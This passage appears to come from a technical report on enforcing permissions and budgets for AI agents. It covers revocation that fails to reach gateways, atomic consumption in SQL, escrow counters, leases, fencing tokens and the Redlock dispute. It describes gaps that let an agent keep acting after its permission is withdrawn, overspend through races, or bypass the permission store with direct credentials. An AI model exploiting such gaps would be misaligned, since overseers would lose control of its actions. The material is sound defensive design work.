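The zookie prevents old permissions from applying to new content, but it doesn't make every withdrawal immediate. Bob might still be able to open the old text for a short time if the application sends only that text's zookie. Saving a change involves a stricter check against the latest data, but Pang and colleagues don't require that check to be in the same transaction as the write, so someone can still withdraw the permission between the two. For an agent that changes documents, Zanzibar largely solves the problem of outdated permission data but doesn't close the gap between checking and acting.

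A withdrawal may also fail to arrive at all. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, studied agents whose tool calls pass through several gateways, each with its own stored copy of the permission. They divide a withdrawal into six stages:

1. The issuer records it.
2. A sender queues a notice.
3. A receiver acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiver stores it.
5. Every gateway starts to enforce it.
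6. No further effects occur through those gateways during a set observation period.

They then broke the connection between stages 4 and 5 for half of the gateways. Their setup had 16 machines, including eight gateways and two receivers that each served four gateways. Both receivers acknowledged and stored the withdrawal, but a network rule stopped one from passing it on to its gateways. The researchers then sent 225 tool calls, 112 of them to those four gateways. All 112 took effect, creating files or database entries. The result was the same in each of 30 rounds, and in 30 more on a second set of machines. With the connection intact, none of the 225 calls got through.

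The sender had received an acknowledgement, so it treated the notice as delivered and had no reason to resend it. An administrator who looked only at the first four stages would have concluded that the withdrawal had worked.

About 50% of calls got through because of how Liu and colleagues assigned calls to gateways, so the figure does not estimate how often withdrawals fail in practice. But the experiment shows that a permission can remain fully usable after its withdrawal has been acknowledged and stored.

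They also ran a live agent on ten tasks, twice each, and withdrew its permission after its first tool call. When the gateways enforced the withdrawal, they refused all 31 of the agent's later calls. When notice of the withdrawal didn't reach the gateways, all 344 later calls went through, and 145 of them changed files or data. The agent seldom completed its tasks in any version of the test, so the results show what a busy agent can still do after a withdrawal, not what a successful one would do.

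### What "revoked" means as an action progresses

The effect of withdrawing a permission also depends on how far the action has progressed. In an example from *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), a task queues a message and makes a reservation with an outside provider. Its controller then cancels the task, revokes its access token and detects that the program has exited. All three steps succeed, but the queue has already accepted the message, so a worker on another machine can still turn the reservation into a lasting effect.

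Confirmation that an agent has been stopped shows less than it seems to. A cancellation response means only that the system accepted the request or tried to cancel. Revoking a token prevents new uses of it, but may not stop work that a service already accepted or invalidate other credentials that the agent obtained with it. Anything the program handed to other machines remains after the program exits.

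For the $500 payment, withdrawing the approval could have these results:

| Progress of the payment | What "revoked" can mean | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has proposed it | The system discards the request | The agent proposes it again under another permission |
| It is waiting in a queue | The system refuses it on delivery, if it checks the current record then | A worker sends it on the strength of the old check |
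| The gateway has checked it | A later step refuses it, if that step checks again | The adapter sends the money |
| The bank has accepted the order | The bank cancels it, if its rules allow | The transfer settles |
| The money has moved | The permission can't support another payment | The supplier keeps the $500 unless someone arranges a refund |

Some systems convert an approval into a short-lived reservation before the final step. If someone then withdraws the approval, the reservation may remain usable until it expires.

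Zhu and Wang propose that a withdrawal should count as complete only when every service involved has blocked new work under the old permission and accounted for the work it had already accepted. That earlier work may still finish. They also warn against shutting down everything the agent started, because a shared worker may also have valid permission from someone else.

Their design returns one of three results: the old permission can no longer cause new effects, it still can, or there is not enough evidence to tell. A timeout counts as insufficient evidence, never as success. The evidence is also insufficient when an outside service offers no way to inspect or block pending work and sets no expiry time for it.

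## Checking and consuming a permission in one step

To stop two requests from using the same single-use permission, the store has to check and consume it in one atomic operation. Databases have offered such operations for decades, and any of several would work here.

### Compare-and-swap

Compare-and-swap takes a record, the value that the caller expects to find there, and a new value. If the record holds the expected value, the operation writes the new one and reports success. Otherwise it changes nothing and reports failure. No other operation on the record can occur between the comparison and the write. With it, the payment program becomes:

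```
pay(permission_id, payee, amount):
    record = store.read(permission_id)
    if record does not match payee and amount:
        return "refused"
    if not store.compare_and_swap(permission_id, "unused", "used"):
        return "refused"
    bank.transfer(payee, amount)
    return "paid"
```

The program still reads the record first, to compare the payee and the amount, but this read no longer decides who may pay. Here is the race again, with both requests reading "unused" as before:

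| Time | Request A | Request B | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | reads the record, which matches | | unused |
| 1 ms | | reads the record, which matches | unused |
| 3 ms | swaps "unused" for "used" and succeeds | | used |
| 4 ms | | tries the same swap and fails | used |
| 5 ms | starts the $500 transfer | returns "refused" | used |

Exactly one request succeeds, however many there are. The swaps on a record take effect one at a time. The first finds the record marked "unused", changes it to "used" and succeeds. Nothing changes the record back, so every later swap fails. When checking and consuming are separate steps, two requests can carry them out in six possible orders. Combining each request's check and consumption into one step leaves only two.

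The argument holds only if nothing changes the record back to "unused". If staff reset it after a failed payment, each reset lets one more request through. Comparing only the status can also miss changes to the rest of the record. Suppose someone lowers the permitted amount from $500 to $300 after request A has read the record. A's swap still succeeds, and the payment goes through for $500. Either the payee and amount must not be editable, or the swap must also compare a version number that increases with every change to the record.

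Compare-and-swap can also resolve a race between using a permission and withdrawing it. If the status can change from "unused" to either "used" or "withdrawn", and both changes use compare-and-swap, only one can succeed. A manager whose swap fails learns immediately that the withdrawal came too late to prevent the permission's use. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, use the same method when one agent hands part of its budget to another. The record of the handover can change from "pending" to either "accepted" or "cancelled", but not both.

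### The same rule in SQL

In an SQL database, one statement can do the whole job:

```
UPDATE permissions
SET    status = 'used'
WHERE  id = 4711 AND status = 'unused'
  AND  payee = 'supplier' AND amount = 500;
```

The database reports how many rows the statement changed. The program may proceed with the request if the count is one and must refuse it if the count is zero. A statement that changes no rows doesn't produce an error, so a program that ignores the count will pay anyway. Because the condition includes the payee and the amount, neither can be edited between the check and the update.

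*Transaction Isolation*, a chapter in the manual for the PostgreSQL database, explains why two such updates can't both succeed. If request B's update finds the row while request A's update is still in progress, B waits until A's transaction either commits (making its changes permanent) or rolls back (undoing them). If A commits, the database checks B's WHERE clause again on the new version of the row. The status is now "used", so the row no longer matches and B changes nothing.

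Another option is to leave the permission alone and record its use in a separate table, to which the system only ever adds rows:

```
CREATE TABLE used_permissions (
    permission_id  bigint PRIMARY KEY,
    request_id     text NOT NULL
);

INSERT INTO used_permissions VALUES (4711, 'A')
ON CONFLICT DO NOTHING;
```

PRIMARY KEY imposes a unique constraint, so the table can't hold two rows for the same permission. This design suits permissions that exist as signed documents rather than as rows in a database, and it keeps a record of which request used the permission. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses it in a system for controlling what agents may do with servers and credentials they have obtained. The system's store keeps used keys in tables that don't allow duplicates, and a conflict aborts the whole transaction.

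The same two-request race gives these results:

| Event | Conditional update | Insert with a unique constraint |
|---|---|---|
| A runs its statement | changes "unused" to "used" | adds a row for permission 4711 |
| B runs its statement before A commits | waits | waits |
| A commits | B's condition no longer matches | B's row would be a duplicate |
| Final counts | A: 1 row, B: 0 rows | A: 1 row, B: 0 rows |
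| Final counts if A rolls back instead | B: 1 row | B: 1 row |

The last line shows why the program must commit before sending the payment. If A pays first and its transaction then rolls back, the database treats the permission as unused, B's statement succeeds, and the supplier receives $1,000.

Without the constraint, querying the table of used permissions and inserting a row only if none is there recreates the original race, since two concurrent queries can both come back empty. The constraint prevents this because it takes account of rows that a query can't yet see. According to its documentation, PostgreSQL may skip an insert because of another transaction's row that is still invisible to the inserting statement. The table also has to keep each row until its permission expires. If a clean-up job deletes the row sooner, the permission becomes usable again.

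### A transaction that reads and then writes

A transaction groups statements so that either all of them take effect or none do. It is easy to assume that this also keeps other requests out, and to write:

```
BEGIN;
SELECT status FROM permissions WHERE id = 4711;
-- the program continues only if the answer is 'unused'
UPDATE permissions SET status = 'used' WHERE id = 4711;
COMMIT;
```

A database's isolation level determines how much concurrent transactions can affect each other. At Read Committed, the default in PostgreSQL, a query sees another transaction's changes only if they were committed before the query began. A and B can therefore both read "unused". If A updates the row first, B's update waits until A commits. The database then rechecks B's condition, but the condition specifies only row 4711, which still matches. B overwrites "used" with "used", the database reports one row updated,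 and both requests make the payment.

This is a lost update, like the one in the team's credit counter. Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues (1995), in *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels*, write it as

r1[x] … w2[x] … w1[x] … c1

Transaction 1 reads item x, transaction 2 writes it, and transaction 1 then writes it on the strength of its old reading and commits.

The simplest fix is to put `AND status = 'unused'` back into the update and check how many rows it changed. A second fix is to read the row with `SELECT ... FOR UPDATE`, which locks it. B's read then waits for A to finish and returns "used".

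A third fix is to raise the isolation level to Repeatable Read. PostgreSQL then uses snapshot isolation, which gives each transaction a fixed snapshot of the data from its start. If B tries to update a row that A has changed since B's snapshot, the database rolls B back with an error. The program then has to start again from the beginning. PostgreSQL's advice on retries stresses that this includes rerunning the logic that chooses which values to write. If the program repeated only the failed update, it would mark the record a second time and pay.

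### Two transactions that break a rule together

Snapshot isolation detects a conflict only if two transactions write the same row. Suppose two agents hold one emergency credit each, *x* = 1 and *y* = 1, and the team's rule is that at least one of the two credits must stay unspent. Agent 1 reads both, finds two left and spends *x*. At the same time, agent 2 reads both, finds two left and spends *y*. Each would have kept the rule if it had acted alone, but together they leave nothing. In the notation above, the sequence is

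r1[x] r1[y] r2[x] r2[y] w1[x] w2[y] c1 c2

*A Critique of Snapshot Isolation* (2024) uses this sequence to show two transactions breaking a constraint and leaving both values at zero. Berenson and colleagues call the fault write skew. Their example is a bank that lets one account go negative as long as the customer's accounts add up to at least zero.

A similar fault can occur when a system enforces a budget by adding up the rows of a spending log, which is a natural way to do it. In another example from Berenson and colleagues, a set of tasks may total no more than 8 hours. Two transactions each find 7 hours of tasks and each add a one-hour task, bringing the total to 9. Snapshot isolation detects no conflict because the transactions insert different rows. Berenson and colleagues class this as a phantom, since the rows that cause the trouble didn't exist when the transactions looked.

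One fix is the Serializable level, which guarantees that the transactions that commit have the same effect as if they had run one at a time. PostgreSQL tracks which transactions have read data that others then changed, and rolls one back if the combined result might not match any order of running them one at a time. If PostgreSQL rolls back agent 2's transaction, the program reruns it, finds only one credit left and does not spend it.

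A rerun can produce a different result from the first attempt, as an example on the PostgreSQL wiki shows. In a table of ten black and white dots, one transaction turns the black dots white while another turns the white dots black. The first transaction commits, leaving all ten dots white, and the second fails. When the program reruns the second transaction, it turns all ten dots black.

The guarantee covers only transactions that run at the Serializable level, so a transaction that checks the budget at a weaker level can still break the rule. Even a level named Serializable may not provide the guarantee. Before version 9.1, PostgreSQL's Serializable level provided only snapshot isolation.

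The other fix is to keep the total in a single row that every spender has to update. Write skew then becomes a write conflict on that row, which an ordinary conditional update can handle at the default isolation level.

| Level in PostgreSQL | Read, then write the same row | Write skew |
|---|---|---|
| Read Committed | both can succeed, unless the update repeats the condition or the read locks the row | both can succeed |
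| Repeatable Read | one fails and must start again | both can succeed |
| Serializable | one fails and must start again | one fails and must start again |

Serializable transactions are the more general fix because they also protect rules that aren't expressed as a total. But when many agents compete for the same data, a transaction may need many attempts. For a budget, the single row is usually simpler.

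### Reserving part of a budget

If each action costs a known amount, the single row needs only one number. The update adds the cost to the amount spent, on condition that the result stays within the budget. If the cost isn't known in advance, as with Khan's model calls, the store can set aside a maximum before the action and settle the true cost afterwards. For a budget of *B*, it keeps two totals, *reserved* and *committed*, and offers three atomic operations:

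```
reserve(id, c):                  # c is the most the action can cost
    if reserved + committed + c > B:
        return "refused"
    reserved = reserved + c
    open reservation id for c

commit(id, a):                   # a is the actual cost, at most c
    close reservation id
    reserved = reserved - c
    committed = committed + a

release(id):                     # the action will not happen
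    close reservation id
    reserved = reserved - c
```

Every sequence of these operations keeps the invariant

reserved + committed ≤ *B*

The invariant holds at first because the reserved and committed totals both start at zero. *Reserve* adds *c* only if the new sum stays within *B*. *Commit* changes the sum by *a* − *c*, which is never positive, and *release* lowers it by *c*. Since each operation is atomic, they take effect one at a time, and none can break the invariant. The reserved total is never negative, so the committed total can't exceed *B* either. Wei and Xiong prove this result for a task shared by any number of agents, whatever the timing of their requests.

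The proof relies on two conditions that a program can easily violate. The first is that each reservation closes only once. If a repeated message releases the same $40 twice, the reserved total drops below what agents still have outstanding, and the agents overspend while the two totals still satisfy the invariant. To prevent this, the store can treat the reservation like a single-use permission, using one swap to change its status from "open" to "closed".

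The second condition is that the actual cost stays within the reservation, so reserving a typical cost isn't enough. Zhu and Wang require the component that carries out the action to enforce the maximum, and they don't offer a firm limit for any service where it can't.

### Three agents and a budget of $100

Suppose three agents share $100, and each wants to make a purchase that could cost up to $40:

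| Step | Reserved | Committed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 reserves $40 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Agent 2 reserves $40 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Agent 3 asks for $40 and is refused, since 80 + 40 > 100 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Agent 1 pays $20 and commits it | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Agent 3 asks again and reserves $40 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Agent 2 finds the item sold out and releases its $40 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Agent 3 pays $30 and commits it | 0 | 50 | 50 |

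If the first three requests arrive together, the store still handles them one at a time and refuses whichever comes last. In hindsight, that refusal was unnecessary, because the three agents spent only $50 between them. Khan's Token Budgets experiment had the same drawback, as does any reservation larger than the final cost. Agent 3 succeeded only because it asked again, so a harness that treats a refusal as final will leave money unspent.

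Agent 2 could release its $40 because the purchase had definitely not taken place. A timeout would not have been enough, since the seller might still complete the order.

A purchase may also count against several limits at once. In *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026), each action draws on a budget for the agent, one for its workflow and one for the customer who owns them. In a single atomic step, the *reserve* operation checks all three budgets and adds to them only if they all have room. If it handled them one by one, a refusal at the third would leave amounts set aside in the first two.

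Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also simulated fifty purchasing agents that respond to the same price alert. Each purchase stayed within its own $50,000 limit, but the customer could tolerate a total exposure of only $250,000. With individual limits alone, the agents exceeded that total in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With a shared budget, they never exceeded it. Atomic operations on fifty separate records would not have helped, because no single record held the $250,000 limit.

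Reserving and confirming across the three levels took little time, a median of 2.6 microseconds in memory on one machine. A real store would also have to write each change to disk and, if it ran on several machines, coordinate them.

### Copies that lose contact

All of this assumes a single record. Large systems often keep copies (replicas) in several places, so that a request can use a nearby one and the service survives the loss of a site. Suppose two replicas lose contact while one unit of a budget remains. Each reads 1, approves a request and writes 0. When the connection returns, systems commonly merge the copies by keeping the most recent value. Both values are 0, so the merged record looks correct, although the agents have spent two units. If the replicas logged each deduction and the merge added them up, the balance would be −1, which would reveal the overspending but not prevent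 it.

*Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) measured this fault in Riak, a replicated database. Clients read a counter that started at 6,000 and subtracted from it only if the value they read was positive. They still subtracted more than 6,000 in total, and the excess grew with the number of clients.

No protocol can keep both replicas fully available and also prevent them from approving two uses of the same unit. Zhu and Wang prove this by comparing three situations. In each, two replicas, P and Q, both record that one unit remains, and then they lose contact. If only P receives a request, availability requires P to approve it. If only Q receives one, Q must approve it. If both receive a request, P can't distinguish this from the first situation and Q can't distinguish it from the second, so both approve,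 and two actions use one unit. Making the choices random doesn't help, because both replicas may still approve.

At least one replica must therefore be unable to spend that unit on its own. The designs below ensure this in different ways.

### One store, fixed shares or transferable shares

The most direct approach is to have every agent check and consume permissions through one authoritative store. The store can have backup copies, provided they agree on each change before it reports success. If a backup that lags by even a second takes over after a failure, permissions consumed during that second can be used again.

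A single store slows down distant agents and makes agents depend on the network. Balegas and colleagues measured round trips of 80 to 163 milliseconds between data centres on the two US coasts and in Europe. Agents that can't reach the store have to wait.

Competition for one counter can also slow down a single store. In one setup that Balegas and colleagues tested, clients read the counter, calculated a new value and wrote it back only if no other client had changed it. Half of these conditional writes failed with 100 clients, and 90% failed with 200. A failed swap on a single-use permission is final, but a client that fails to update a counter has to read it and try again, because the failure means only that another client wrote first. If the store does the arithmetic itself, as in the *reserve* operation, requests queue up instead of failing in this way.

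Giving each agent a fixed share of the budget at the start avoids the shared store. Each agent can spend its share without asking anyone, even when disconnected. The shares add up to *B*, so total spending can't exceed it. However, some of the budget may go unused. Each share may be too small for any purchase, as with Khan's budget split in three, and money given to an agent that turns out not to need it sits idle. A single-use permission can't be split, so only one agent can hold it.

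Transferable shares, also known as escrow, let agents or sites pass on what they don't need. Balegas and colleagues call their version a bounded counter. In their example, a counter starts at 40 and must not fall below 10, which leaves 30 units to spend. Replica 0 starts with all 30 and gives 10 to each of the other two. Replica 1 later adds one new unit to the budget. After some spending, the accounts are:

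| Replica | Created | Received | Given away | Spent | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The replicas have 20 units left between them, and the counter stands at 30. Each may spend up to its own remainder:

left = created + received − given away − spent

A replica can rely on this figure even if its information about the others is out of date. Only replica 1 records what replica 1 creates, transfers to others and consumes, so its record of those amounts is always current. The figure may omit only a recent transfer from another replica, in which case it is too low. Recorded amounts never decrease, so the replicas merge their records by taking the larger of the two values for each entry.

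Escrow narrows the scope of the atomic operation but doesn't remove the need for one. Each replica still has to process its requests one at a time. Otherwise two local requests could consume the same unit, which is the original race on a smaller scale.

When a replica runs low, it requests half the difference between its share and that of a replica with more units, which never transfers more than half of what it has. In the tests, using units from the local share took about 2 milliseconds longer than using an unprotected counter. Delays rose sharply when a replica had to fetch more units, which happened more often as the budget ran out. *Just-Right Consistency* (2018), which proposes the same counter for a health system's budget, describes such cases as rare. That is reasonable for a large budget, but a permission for one or two uses is always close to its limit.

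| | One authoritative store | Fixed shares | Transferable shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | a round trip to the store for every request | none | little, except when a share runs out |
| If the network splits | agents that can't reach the store must wait | each agent can spend its own share | each site can spend its own share, but nothing can cross the split |
| Stranded budget | only open reservations | shares of idle agents | shares at unreachable sites and units in transit |

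Balegas and colleagues point out that if a site fails permanently, the surviving replicas have a record of its share and can recover it. But that record may lack the site's last purchases, so recovering the whole share could allow overspending. Zhu and Wang are more cautious, freeing the budget behind an unresolved action only with proof that the action didn't happen and can't happen later. Without that proof, they accept that the budget may be lost.

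A single store seems the better choice for most agent systems. Balegas and colleagues wanted to avoid delays of about a tenth of a second, which matter on a busy website but are short compared with the time an agent's model calls take. Escrow makes more sense when agents must keep working through a network failure and the budget is large enough to divide.

### What the store guarantees

The amounts that the store has admitted and not released on this record never add up to more than *B*. For a single-use permission, *B* is 1 and nothing releases it, so at most one request ever gets through. This guarantee holds only if the store is linearizable, doesn't lose changes it has confirmed, and handles every request. An agent that holds the bank's password, for example, can bypass the store and pay without consuming the permission.

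The guarantee does not cover whether the permission should have been given, so the store will consume a permission that someone approved by mistake just as reliably as a sound one. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler describe a similar limitation of their budget, which caps the charges that the system declares but not the losses that follow if those charges are too low.

Admitting an action once does not guarantee that it happens exactly once. The program may crash after consuming the permission but before paying, so the supplier gets nothing, or the adapter may send the same order to the bank twice.

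The store also can't prevent a second permission for the same decision, because that would be a separate record with its own limit. Wei and Xiong show that if someone splits a goal into *n* tasks and each receives a new budget of *B*, the total can reach *nB* without exceeding any single limit. They propose drawing every new task's budget from a budget that belongs to the person behind the tasks, using the same atomic reservation.

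## Locks and leases around slow agents

A store can check and consume a permission in one operation only if it holds everything the check needs. Before paying the $500 invoice, the gateway may also have to query the supplier's billing system to see whether the invoice is still due, and no single database statement covers both systems. The usual alternative is a lock, which provides mutual exclusion: only one request can hold it at a time, and any other request has to wait. The program takes the lock, checks, acts, records the result and releases the lock:

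```
pay(permission_id, payee, amount):
    lock = locks.acquire(permission_id)      # waits if another request holds it
    try:
        record = store.read(permission_id)
        if record.status is not "unused"
           or record does not match payee and amount
           or billing.is_cancelled(record.invoice):
            return "refused"
        bank.transfer(payee, amount)
        store.write(permission_id, "used")
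        return "paid"
    finally:
        lock.release()
```

Request B can't start its check until request A has marked the record, so the four orders in which both requests pass can no longer occur.

A lock like this is advisory, meaning it excludes only programs that ask for it. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes Google's lock service, which also provides advisory locks. The gateway's lock prevents double consumption, but the supplier's billing system doesn't take it before cancelling an invoice, so the permission can still go stale between the check and the transfer.

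### Locks that leave a gap

A lock in a program's memory works only within that program, so if a company runs two copies of its gateway, the lock can't stop them from handling conflicting requests at the same time. Copies on separate machines need a lock in a service they share.

Agents that share a permission also need to agree on what the lock covers. TanStack's *Locks* describes a lock that lets one caller at a time run the protected code for a given key. In its example, the key is a conversation thread, and the lock ensures that only one worker creates the thread's sandbox (an isolated workspace). Two threads that draw on the same permission would have different keys, so this lock would not stop them from using the permission at the same time. To protect a permission, the key should identify the permission itself or the budget it draws on.

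As with Khan's lock on a shared budget, the protection also fails if any code can make the payment without taking the lock, such as a retry job or an administrator's script that calls the bank directly. Ordinary tests are unlikely to catch this, because it causes errors only when two requests overlap. Putting the lock inside the one function that has the bank's credentials is safer, because nobody then has to remember to take it.

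The third mistake is harder to see. Here the program takes the lock every time it touches the record, but releases it between the check and the consumption:

```
with lock(permission_id):
    ok = (store.read(permission_id).status is "unused")    # check
if ok:
    bank.transfer(payee, amount)                           # act
    with lock(permission_id):
        store.write(permission_id, "used")                 # consume
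```

Request B can take the lock between A's two locked blocks and read "unused", so all six orders are possible again. A programmer might separate the blocks deliberately to avoid holding the lock during a slow transfer. Merging them prevents this problem. If the transfer is too slow for that, the program can mark the record in the first block, release the lock and then pay.

Some systems can replace the lock with a database. OpenClaw moved approvals for running commands from lock files to a shared SQLite database, according to the release notes in its *Get started*. A program creates a lock file to signal that it holds a lock, but this works only if every other program checks for the file. A database applies its transaction rules to every program that uses it.

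### Leases and paused holders

A program that crashes while holding a lock never releases it, so later requests wait forever. A lease avoids this because it is a lock, or some other right, that expires after a set time. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed the idea for computers that keep local copies of shared files. In their design, a crash or a lost message could slow the system down but not make the data wrong, and short leases kept the delay small.

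Expiry reopens the race, however, if the holder can still act after its lease has ended. Suppose that each request takes a 30-second lease and then has a language model compare the invoice with the purchase order before paying:

| Time | Request A | Request B | Lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | takes the lease and reads "unused" | | A |
| 2 s | starts the model call | | A |
| 30 s | is still waiting for the model | | expired |
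| 31 s | | takes the lease and reads "unused" | B |
| 40 s | | pays $500, marks the record and releases the lease | free |
| 47 s | receives the model's reply and pays $500 | | free |

Checking the time just before paying would catch this case, since A's lease ended 17 seconds earlier. But a program can also pause after its last check. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) gives the example of garbage collection, which can stop a program while its runtime reclaims unused memory. Such pauses have sometimes lasted several minutes, and the database HBase once had this kind of bug. The network can also delay a request that the program sent in time, as in an incident at GitHub where packets took about 90 seconds to arrive.

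A longer lease is less likely to expire before the program finishes, but if the program crashes, other requests wait longer for the lease to expire. The program can also renew its lease in the background while it waits for a slow model call, but the renewals stop if the whole program pauses.

### Fencing tokens

Kleppmann's remedy is a fencing token, a number that the lock service issues with each lock and increases every time. In his example, client 1 receives token 33 and pauses until its lease expires. Client 2 receives token 34 and writes to a storage server, which keeps a record of the highest token it has processed. When client 1 resumes and sends its own write with token 33, the server rejects it. If *h* is the highest token so far, the rule for a request with token *t* is:

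- if *t* ≥ *h*, accept the request and set *h* to *t*
- if *t* < *h*, reject the request

If the bank followed this rule, it would reject A's payment at 47 seconds, because it had already processed B's payment with a higher token.

The bank has to compare the tokens as part of making the payment. If the gateway compared them and then forwarded the payment, a delay between the gateway and the bank would recreate the race. The lock service can't compare them either, because A doesn't contact it again before paying. Hazelcast's *Distributed Locks are Dead; Long Live Distributed Locks!*, a vendor's account of a lock built on Kleppmann's idea, also stresses that every component has to take part in the protocol.

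Fencing tokens also don't prevent both holders from paying. Suppose A's payment reaches the bank at 35 seconds, after B has read "unused" but before B pays. The bank has not yet received token 34, so it accepts A's payment with token 33 and then B's with 34, and the supplier receives $1,000. To prevent this, B has to present its token when it first reads the record, and the resource has to raise *h* at that point. Kleppmann recommends using tokens for every access under the lock, but in the invoice example B reads from the permission store and pays through the bank, so the store's record of token 34 would not help the bank reject A's payment.

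### The Redlock dispute

Kleppmann wrote his post to criticize Redlock, a locking algorithm for the data store Redis. A client requests a lock with a time limit from several independent Redis servers, typically five. It holds the lock if a majority grant it quickly enough, so the system can keep working if one server fails.

Kleppmann distinguishes two purposes for a lock, and how reliable the lock must be depends on which one it serves. A lock for efficiency keeps a system from doing the same work twice, so an occasional failure does little harm. A lock for correctness prevents serious harm such as lost data, and a lock that guards a payment is of this kind. Kleppmann considers Redlock needlessly complicated for efficiency, where one Redis server would do, and unsafe for correctness.

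He objects that Redlock can't supply fencing tokens, because it gives each lock a random value instead of an increasing number. His other objection is that a clock error can let two clients hold the lock at once. Suppose client 1 obtains the lock from servers A, B and C. The clock on C then jumps forward, so the lock expires there too early, and client 2 obtains it from C, D and E, which gives both clients a majority of the five servers.

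Redlock's designer, Salvatore Sanfilippo (antirez, 2016), replied on his blog the next day. He agreed that Redis should use a monotonic clock, which doesn't jump when someone adjusts the time. He argued that the servers would then only need to measure durations to within a modest error, which ordinary computers can do. Kleppmann had also described a client that pauses while the servers' replies are on their way and resumes after the lock has expired. Sanfilippo pointed out that Redlock handles this case because the client checks the elapsed time again once it has the replies. A pause after that check is still dangerous, but he noted that every lock with an expiry time has this problem.

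Antirez's main objection to fencing was that a resource able to compare tokens could usually prevent the race without a strong lock. People often need locks for things that can't compare tokens, such as an outside service or a physical object. He argued that Redlock's random value is enough if the resource supports conditional writes. Each client first stores its value in the resource, and later writes only if that value is still there. This would also prevent the double payment at 35 seconds if the bank supported it, because B would have replaced A's value before reading anything.

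In a note added to his post, Kleppmann acknowledged some good points in the reply but stood by his conclusions. According to *The Redlock Algorithm*, a later page on Sanfilippo's site, both men agree that fencing tokens give stronger guarantees where the resource supports them. If a failed lock could corrupt data catastrophically, the page recommends fencing or a consensus-based system, in which a group of servers must agree on each change.

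For permissions, the two arguments lead to much the same conclusion. A store that can compare tokens can also consume a permission atomically, so it doesn't need a lock to stop the permission from being used twice. If the bank can't reject a late or repeated request, the lock is the only protection, and a long enough pause can still lead to two payments.

### Deadlock and the order of locks

A request may need more than one lock. Suppose a payment locks its permission and then the team's budget, while a job that revises the budget locks the same two in the opposite order. If each has taken its first lock, each waits for the other and neither can continue, which is called a deadlock.

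A common way to prevent deadlock is to number all the locks and require every program to take them in increasing order. A deadlock needs a circle of programs, each waiting for a lock that the next one holds. Let L₁ be the lock that program 1 is waiting for. Program 2 holds L₁, so under the rule it can only be waiting for a lock with a higher number, L₂. Continuing around a circle of *k* programs gives

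L₁ < L₂ < … < L*ₖ* < L₁

which is impossible, since no number is less than itself.

Taking locks in ascending numerical order is easy only if the programmer can list the necessary locks beforehand. If a program turns out to need a lower-numbered lock halfway through, it has to release the higher ones, start again and repeat its checks, because another request may have changed the records in the meantime. Many databases instead let deadlocks occur, detect them and cancel one of the transactions involved.

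### Why agents strain locks

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a model's reasoning takes seconds to minutes, whereas a tool usually runs in milliseconds. If an agent holds a lock while the model reasons, everyone else who needs that lock waits. A lock can serve up to 72,000 requests an hour if each holds it for 50 milliseconds, but only 20 if each holds it for three minutes.

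It is also hard to predict what an agent will read. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues note in *CoAgent* (2026) that agents search entire code repositories and list everything in a system to get their bearings. Locking all of that would block many other agents, and taking locks in a fixed order helps little when nobody can list them beforehand. Agents could manage their own locks, but Yang and colleagues warn that this demands much more of the model than having the surrounding software enforce the rules.

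For a permission, the best solution is usually to let the agent plan without a lock. Once the tool call is ready, the harness takes the lock, checks everything again and acts, so it holds the lock only for as long as the checks and the bank take. If the plan is out of date by then, the harness refuses the call. Refusal works less well for shared work such as a codebase, because it can waste many minutes of reasoning.

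### CoAgent's notices and repairs

Lyu and colleagues designed CoAgent for shared work of this kind. One of their examples uses Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Agent A must find every service that runs a faulty version and restore the correct one, while agent B must create a test copy of one of those services. A lists the services before the copy exists, and B reads the version number before A has corrected it. Both agents report success, but the copy runs the faulty version. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have ended up with the correct version.

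Databases have two standard ways to prevent such results. In two-phase locking, each agent takes a shared lock on whatever it reads and an exclusive lock on whatever it writes, and holds every lock until it finishes. Optimistic concurrency control lets agents work without locks, but restarts an agent if another has changed something it read.

CoAgent instead ranks the agents before they start and aims for the result they would have produced by working one after another in that order. They all work at the same time, and their changes take effect immediately. Every tool declares what it reads and writes, which allows software between the agents and the tools to handle conflicts as follows:

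- When an agent reads something, the result leaves out changes by agents ranked after it.
- If an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has already read, the later one receives a notice before its next step. Its model decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected work.
- If changes to the same item arrive in the wrong order, the software undoes them and applies them again in the right order. Each tool prepares for this by saving what it needs to reverse its own changes.

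Notices go only from earlier-ranked agents to later-ranked ones. If they went both ways, two agents could keep invalidating each other's work forever. In the Kubernetes example, B received a notice about the new version and corrected that one setting in its copy. The two agents finished in 32.8 seconds, compared with 50.2 when they worked one after the other, 53.1 with two-phase locking and 63.7 with optimistic control.

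To compare the methods more widely, Lyu and colleagues ran ten pairs of tasks ten times each with the model DeepSeek v4 flash. Half came from a benchmark of office work and half from one of Kubernetes maintenance. Speed and model cost in the table are relative to running the agents one after the other:

| Method | Speed | Model cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | about 1.5× | about the same | correct in only 13% of trials |
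| Two-phase locking | 1.04× | substantially higher | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic control | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 restarts per trial |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | 1.15× | correctness about 5% lower than one after the other |

The deadlocks arose because both agents took many shared locks while reading and then blocked each other when they tried to write. Taking locks in a fixed order would not always prevent this, because if both agents hold a shared lock on the same record and both need to write to it, neither can get the exclusive lock. An agent could take the exclusive lock from the start, but it often hasn't decided yet what it will change.

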